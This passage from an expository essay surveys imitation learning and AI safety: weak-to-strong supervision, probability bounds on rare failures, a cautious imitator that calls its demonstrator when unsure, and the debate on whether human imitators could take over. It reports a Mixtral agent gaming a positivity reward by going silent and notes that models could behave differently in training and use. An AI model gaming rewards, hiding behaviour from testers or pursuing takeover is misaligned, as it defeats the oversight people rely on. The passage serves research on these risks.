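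1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. These labels contain its mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a larger model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

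If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. A student that does no better than its supervisor recovers none of the gap.

| Task | Typical gap recovered with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
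| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, even though they were trained only to reproduce the supervisors' labels. Pretraining may again explain this. Suppose the task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and the supervisor mislabels some at random. The student, a larger model, can already tell the two kinds of review apart, and using that ability is easier than learning each random mistake.

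Some of the supervisor's mistakes may be easy for the student to learn. If the supervisor labels every sarcastic review as favourable, a student that recognises sarcasm can learn to do the same. This would lower its loss, but it would then be predicting the supervisor's labels instead of the correct ones. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning would lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

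The students showed signs of learning their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data.

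To discourage such copying, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not help on every dataset and made some results worse.

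A little algebra shows why a student has to depart from its teacher to do better. For a question with a numerical answer, let y be the right answer, t the teacher's and s the student's. Then

(y − s)² = (y − t)² + (t − s)² + 2(y − t)(t − s)

The terms on the right are the teacher's squared error, the student's squared distance from the teacher, and a product that can be negative. If the right answer is 10 and the teacher predicts 8, the teacher's squared error is 4. A student that predicts 9 has a squared error of 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, while one that predicts 7 has 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Both are equally far from the teacher, but only the first is closer than the teacher to the right answer. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) uses this kind of identity to show that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly is left with exactly the teacher's error.

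Theoretical work from 2026 has clarified which departures from the teacher help the student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which student and teacher both fit linear formulas. The student can filter out much of the teacher's random error, but it is also limited by what the teacher can't represent, even when it could have learned this from correct data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for such filtering: the student has more capacity, its training constrains it more strongly, or its training stops early. The paper studies a case with none of these and finds that the number of examples the teacher labels also matters.

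The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best one, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues. For example, if one supervisor misjudges 20% of film reviews, all of them sarcastic, and another misjudges a random 30%, a student that filters out scattered mistakes could learn more from the second. These theories concern much simpler learners than language models, so they explain the effect but don't predict how much of the gap a current model would recover.

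Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may be easier than the real problem. A future model will have learned from pretraining what human judgments and mistakes look like, so it may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. The models in these experiments had also read a great deal of human work at the level they were meant to reach, and abilities beyond that level may be harder to bring out.

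### Copying what people know and copying how they learn

People who work on a problem for months or years sometimes gain abilities that nobody had before. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model can't learn to do this by copying what people do.

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict the moves of another network as that network learns an Atari game by trial and error. The training data runs from the network's first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it continues the sequence. Byrnes predicts that it won't improve beyond what it saw. The original network got better through many changes to its weights, each building on earlier ones. To keep improving, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions more changes without changing its own weights.

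Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the demonstrator's learning rule and keep applying it, but argues that real transformers can't. For example, a model may imitate a person as they were before and after a month of studying a new branch of maths, but it can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would carry over to a field missing from its training data.

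One reader replied that a model can write notes to itself, which become part of its input, so later reasoning can build on them even though the weights stay the same. Byrnes answered that notes help only if the model can understand them. He predicts that a model that had never encountered linear algebra could not extend the subject after being given textbooks on it, because it would process every new token with the same weights and the same lack of understanding. Nobody has run this experiment. The reader thinks models could learn to write explanations suited to themselves.

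Another reader attributes the limit to transformers rather than imitation, since a network with a large internal memory that it updates as it runs could, in principle, copy a learning rule. A third reader reported training a small network of this type to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines. The network trained on 50 rounds but kept learning successfully up to round 100. That learning rule is very simple, but the example suggests that a network can copy at least some ways of learning by imitation.

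To test whether an imitator can copy how a system learns, Byrnes proposes recording the system while it is learning, stopping well before it has finished improving, and training an imitator on that recording alone. If the imitator then went well past the best performance in the recording, it would have copied something about how to learn. If it only reached that level sooner than the original system did, it could have just copied the best strategy it saw. Byrnes thinks published claims of success have not ruled out this second explanation.

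Even if the argument is right, it applies only to what a model can gain from imitation while its weights are frozen. Developers can keep training a model on its own successful work, or use reinforcement learning. Byrnes would credit any lasting improvement to that further training rather than the original imitation, and he says the argument doesn't rule out superintelligent language models.

### Tasks nobody can demonstrate or check

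Some tasks are beyond every demonstrator but still easy to check. Nobody can show a model how to play perfect chess, but the rules determine who won, so developers can reward a model's own successful attempts. Burns and colleagues consider harder cases, such as a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not write a better version themselves, or reliably judge whether the model's code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run.

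Developers could train the model on easy cases, where people's labels are reliable, and hope that it applies the same standard to hard ones. They could also proceed in small steps, with each model supervising one slightly stronger than itself. On the chess puzzles, adding intermediate models kept accuracy rising as the final student got larger, whereas accuracy levelled off with a single large step. Adding them improved results only slightly on the language questions and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

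Progress on such tasks would also be hard to measure. Researchers need correct answers to calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered, and Burns and colleagues checked their students against them many times while developing their methods. Without correct answers, nobody can tell whether a student that disagrees with its supervisor has corrected a mistake or made one, and training that strengthens the student's confidence would reinforce its answer either way.

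## What can be guaranteed about an imitator's behaviour

When people can't judge every output of an imitator, they may still be able to prove something about its behaviour as a whole. Guarantees of this kind come in three strengths. For a delivery van whose policy copies human drivers, they might read as follows:

| Strength | Example |
|---|---|
| Average performance | On average, the policy delivers at least 99% as many parcels as the drivers do |
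| Bound on rare events | The policy runs someone over in fewer than one in a billion drives |
| Safe behaviour in every situation | The policy never runs anyone over, on any road |

Foster and colleagues proved guarantees about average performance on long tasks. A policy that drives a van can have an excellent average and still cause disasters far too often, because one terrible drive in 100,000 barely changes the average. A bound on how often disasters happen would rule that out, but only for the range of drives it covers. If the company moved the van to a city with much steeper streets, the bound might no longer hold. A guarantee for every situation would cover the new city too.

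### From similar runs to similar risks

One way to bound the risk of any event is to compare complete runs. Let P(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces the trajectory τ, and Q(τ) the probability that the imitator does. The total variation distance between the two is

δ = Σ (over trajectories with Q(τ) > P(τ)) of [ Q(τ) − P(τ) ]

Suppose the event of interest is a crash. The imitator's crash probability minus the demonstrator's is the sum of Q(τ) − P(τ) over all trajectories that contain a crash. This sum is largest if it includes every positive difference and no negative one, and it then equals δ. So for any event,

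Q(event) ≤ P(event) + δ

If δ is 0.01 and each run earns a reward between 0 and 1, the imitator's average reward is within 0.01 of the demonstrator's, which many developers would be happy with. But if people cause a certain disaster only once in a billion runs, the bound still allows the imitator to cause it in about one run in 100, which is ten million times as often.

The proof by Foster and colleagues supports a somewhat better bound. It limits the squared Hellinger distance h², which is the sum of (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² over all trajectories. If the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

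h² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/γ) / n

where n and |Π| again count the demonstrations and the policies available to the learner. This holds even if the demonstrator's choices vary. Sorting the trajectories into those with a crash and those without can't increase the distance, so √Q(crash) is at most √P(crash) + h. If the demonstrator never crashes, the imitator's crash probability is therefore at most h². With a logarithm of 20, it takes 4,000 demonstrations to limit this probability to 1%, and 40 billion to limit it to one in a billion.

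### Rare additions cost almost nothing

The log loss explains why so many demonstrations are necessary. Take a policy that matches the demonstrator perfectly, except that in a fraction ε of its runs it does something no demonstrator ever did. Every recorded run is then slightly less likely under this policy, by a factor of 1 − ε. The loss per run rises by

−log(1 − ε) ≈ ε

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. The three-token answer about Canberra had a loss of 2.30 nats, and the additions below cost far less:

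| Probability of the added behaviour | Extra loss per recorded run, in nats | Expected occurrences in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 |

If InstructGPT had added a harmful behaviour to one answer in 13,000, its total loss on its roughly 13,000 demonstrations would have risen by about one nat. The demonstrations would be only 2.7 times as likely under the same policy without the behaviour, which is weak evidence for preferring that policy.

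Reversing the KL divergence helps less than one might expect. KL(learner‖demonstrator) is infinite if the learner ever does something the demonstrator would never do. But if the demonstrator would do it once in a billion runs and the learner does it once in a thousand, the divergence is only about 0.013. A training method that samples the learner's own runs would also need about a thousand of them to produce the behaviour once.

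### What clean tests can show

Testing has a similar limit. Suppose a model completes n independent test runs without a failure. If it failed with probability p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so testers can put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. A record of 300 clean runs gives a limit of 1%. A limit of one in a billion takes three billion clean runs.

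The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate exact limits of this sort for a model's answers to one fixed prompt. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but gave four at 1.0, so a limit calculated at 0.7 would have misled anyone using the model at 1.0. Users also don't choose prompts the way testers do. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that deliberate attacks and accidental changes in the inputs can make catastrophic failures much more common. A system that can tell training from use could also behave differently in each.

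Even when conditions match, a low limit on the failure rate can allow many failures. After 10,000 answers without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people now query models billions of times a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in use.

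Researchers can reduce the number of samples by looking for failures more cleverly. *Estimating Tail Risks* creates an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and samples from that. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version writes an answer 20% of the time and the original writes it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005. This method can estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such failure. But the estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original model's harmful answers.

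Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers, steering towards harmful ones, and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. If the judge of what counts as harmful is reliable, the total is a guaranteed lower limit on the risk. A low total doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

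A different approach is to change the imitator so that it acts only when it has good reason to believe that the demonstrator might do the same. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an algorithm for this. It begins with a list of candidate policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with an initial weight. At every step, it does the following:

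1. It ranks the candidates by their current weight.
2. It makes a shortlist. A candidate goes on the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any candidate on the shortlist gives to that action.
4. It acts according to these lowest probabilities. If the candidates disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator calls the demonstrator, who acts instead.
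5. After each action by the demonstrator, it multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose three candidates are on the shortlist when a van meets an unfamiliar obstacle:

| | Brake | Steer left | Carry on | Call the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Candidate B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
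| Candidate C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

If A is the demonstrator's true policy, the van never carries on, since neither the imitator nor the demonstrator would choose that. An ordinary average of the three candidates would give carrying on some probability. The van steers left 45% of the time, which is more often than it would under the demonstrator alone. The imitator chooses this 30% of the time by itself, and the demonstrator adds another 15% (0.5 × 0.3).

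In general, as long as the true policy is on the shortlist, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, where θ is the probability that it asks the demonstrator for help at that step. These factors multiply over a run, so ten steps with θ = 0.5 could make a sequence of actions about 58 times as likely. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often for events to unfold much as they would have under the demonstrator.

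Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Let w be the initial weight of the true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. Then the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, however long the run, is at most

s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

Calls may never stop, but they must become rare. The true policy stays on the shortlist for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far smaller than w.

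The main theorem is about events that would be unlikely under the demonstrator. If such an event has probability p over t steps, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains on the shortlist is at most

t²s / [ log(t²s / 27p) − 3 · log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³

Unlike the total variation bound, this bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two possible actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.01 and a run of only 100 steps, it falls below 1 only when p is less than about 10^−4,600, so the theorem gives no usable number for realistic risks. It does show that an imitator can, in principle, have this kind of protection even in a world that never restarts after a mistake. Most earlier theory, including that of DAgger, assumes that the learner can start again.

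The algorithm did much better than the bound in a toy simulation. The demonstrator was a travel agent who chose the features of restaurants for three clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidates. Over 32,768 steps, it called the agent about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of 20 runs, but this shows only that the chance of losing a client in a run is below about 14%.

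### What the cautious imitator needs

The proof requires the true policy to be among the candidates, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. The developer also has to choose α without knowing w. For the theorem on unlikely events, the world must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. In practice, the demonstrator must also be available at all times, and waiting for an answer must be safe. Waiting is usually safe for a chatbot but may not be for a van in the middle of a junction.

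The number of calls could be enormous. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post that introduced the method, one reader imagined many wrong candidates that each predict the demonstrator perfectly except at one dangerous moment, which is different for each candidate. The imitator would have to ask at every one of these moments, so the number of calls would grow in proportion to 1/w, and w could be extremely small for a detailed model of a person.

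The post's author replied that most wrong candidates would make mistakes on ordinary data, so that early answers would eliminate large numbers of them at once. Another reader proposed calling the demonstrator only when dangerous candidates could have tipped the decision. If these hold at most a share m of the initial weight, the number of calls is roughly

log(1/m) + m/w

With m = 0.01 and w = 0.0001, that comes to about 100. The first reader accepted this for a demonstrator who never varies, but thought m/w might be 2^100 or more. Nobody in the discussion could calculate the ratio, because it depends on how much simpler a dangerous candidate can be than the true one.

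Computing time is another obstacle. In the general version, the candidates are all the computer programs that could describe the demonstrator's behaviour, and the imitator has to keep a weight for each. Nobody has found a practical approximation that preserves the guarantee. A developer could train several networks and call a person whenever the networks disagree, but they might all make the same mistake.

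Other methods use different signs of uncertainty. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks a mentor when its situation is far from any it has already asked about, and aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act. The method's performance bound worsens exponentially with the number of measurements used to describe a situation, so it is most useful for simple inputs. The paper also proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn which actions are worthwhile.

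### The argument that human imitators would not take over

Some researchers think that a weaker form of assurance is enough for the worst outcomes. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which AI Magazine published in 2025, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. Their basic argument has four premises:

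1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

The premise about history shows little about what people would do with the means to take total control, because nobody has had them. The argument is stronger if an imitator of people also lacks those means. Cohen and Hutter make this point about a model writing a story in which an AI takes over the world. A human author can outline such a plot but doesn't know a plan that would work, so an accurate imitation of the author's writing wouldn't contain one either. That reasoning is less reassuring about thousands of fast copies working together, which could do things that no single person can.

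Most of the dispute is about the premise that the imitation will be good. David Krueger argued in *imitation learning considered unsafe* (2019) that because people plan, a system that predicts their decisions well will probably learn something like their planning. It won't learn it exactly, and a small error could matter a great deal. For example, people plan over a limited period and stop when a result is good enough, but the system might learn to plan without those limits. A person booking a holiday looks for a decent hotel, whereas a planner with no limits might find unlimited money and influence useful because they would help with every future holiday too.

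Cohen and Hutter reply that the data are strong evidence against such a planner. People's actions, even very careful ones, look nothing like those of someone who would take over the world to guarantee a booking. A model could act like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few special ones, but that would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. They expect an advanced learner to find any small change to the model that would improve its predictions.

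This is a good reply when the two planners would act differently in recorded situations, as they often would. An agent that valued unlimited influence would probably handle money and favours differently from most people, which would increase the loss. The reply is weaker if the planners would differ only when an unusual opportunity arises, because the recordings are then consistent with both. Cohen and Hutter expect training to favour the human version, but they don't measure how strongly.

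They also answer an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain a planner, which might then pursue its own ends. They reply that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. A simulated manager may plan to order computer parts, but no parts arrive unless something sends the emails. Many AI agents now do send emails and run commands, so their plans could take effect. If the imitation were accurate, the plan would still be that of a human manager.

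### Rare departures and human faults

A low average loss still allows rare departures from human behaviour, so even a very good imitator might occasionally do something no person would. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues that when a system can't imitate exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates its goal. An error that is small by one measure can therefore have large consequences.

Independent slips are unlikely to add up to a takeover, which would require a long series of competent actions. If a takeover required ten decisions that no person would make, and the imitator made each with an independent probability of one in 1,000, the chance of all ten would be 10^−30. A single switch to a different way of acting is more worrying, because all ten decisions could follow from it. If such a switch were rare, it would barely affect the log loss.

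Cohen and Hutter would say that training is unlikely to produce this second way of acting because it does nothing to improve predictions, but that doesn't quantify the risk. Cohen's more rigorous answer is the cautious imitator, which, unlike ordinary behaviour cloning, would call the demonstrator if a candidate on its shortlist didn't predict the switch.

People lie, make mistakes and commit crimes, and an accurate imitator may do so too. Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns only total control and extinction, and human imitation offers much less protection against smaller harms. Many people know how to run a fraud, even if they don't know how to take over the world, and an imitation of one of them could run it thousands of times. A developer could choose honest demonstrators, but would then have to rely on the system imitating them in situations their demonstrations don't cover.

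### When training continues after imitation

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict powerful long-term planners without placing the same burdens on imitators. But most chatbots go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so an exemption for pure imitators would not cover them. Further fine-tuning on examples alone can also produce traits that nobody meant to teach.

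A common safeguard is a KL penalty like InstructGPT's, which keeps the model near the imitator it started as. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty may not keep the model close to the people the imitator copied. Suppose the imitator does something once in 1,000 runs that the demonstrators never do. If later training leaves that rate unchanged, KL(new model‖imitator) is zero and KL(demonstrators‖imitator), the usual direction, is only 0.001, but KL(new model‖demonstrators) is infinite.

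Further training can also make the rare behaviour common. Switching to it in every run adds a KL divergence of log(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. A limit of 10 nats for the whole run would allow this, as well as any complete pattern of behaviour that the imitator produces with a probability of at least one in 22,000.

More demonstrations may not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrator. When something unprecedented happens, this imitator still assigns some probability to the demonstrator switching to a simple new behaviour. The researchers prove that a reward-seeking agent can then adopt a nearly reward-maximising policy with limited KL divergence from the imitator. That divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are, and not directly on the amount of training data. Simple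 unprecedented events become rarer with more experience, but extremely slowly.

They looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher and the original model played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, but its total divergence from the original model could not exceed 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the switch to silence, and staying silent afterwards added very little.

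With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence less completely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from the people in the training data than from the model that imitated them. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the agent's in 89% of cases with the 20-nat limit and 85% with the 10-nat limit. The experiment shows that rare behaviours left over from imitation can matter more once a reward favours them. However, silence is a harmless failure, and the experiment doesn't show that an agent would find a dangerous policy in the same way.

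Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions that become more likely under such a limit are those that maximise the reward, even if the starting model copies the demonstrator perfectly. Their preferred solution is to measure the KL divergence from the cautious imitator. As long as the true policy stays on its shortlist, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so

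KL(new model‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(new model‖demonstrator)

Under Cohen and colleagues' proposal, limiting how far a new model can move from the imitator also limits how far it can move from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take a certain action, a model within the limit can't take it either. The new model would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and the limit could keep it from finding useful strategies that people would never try. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator it depends on.
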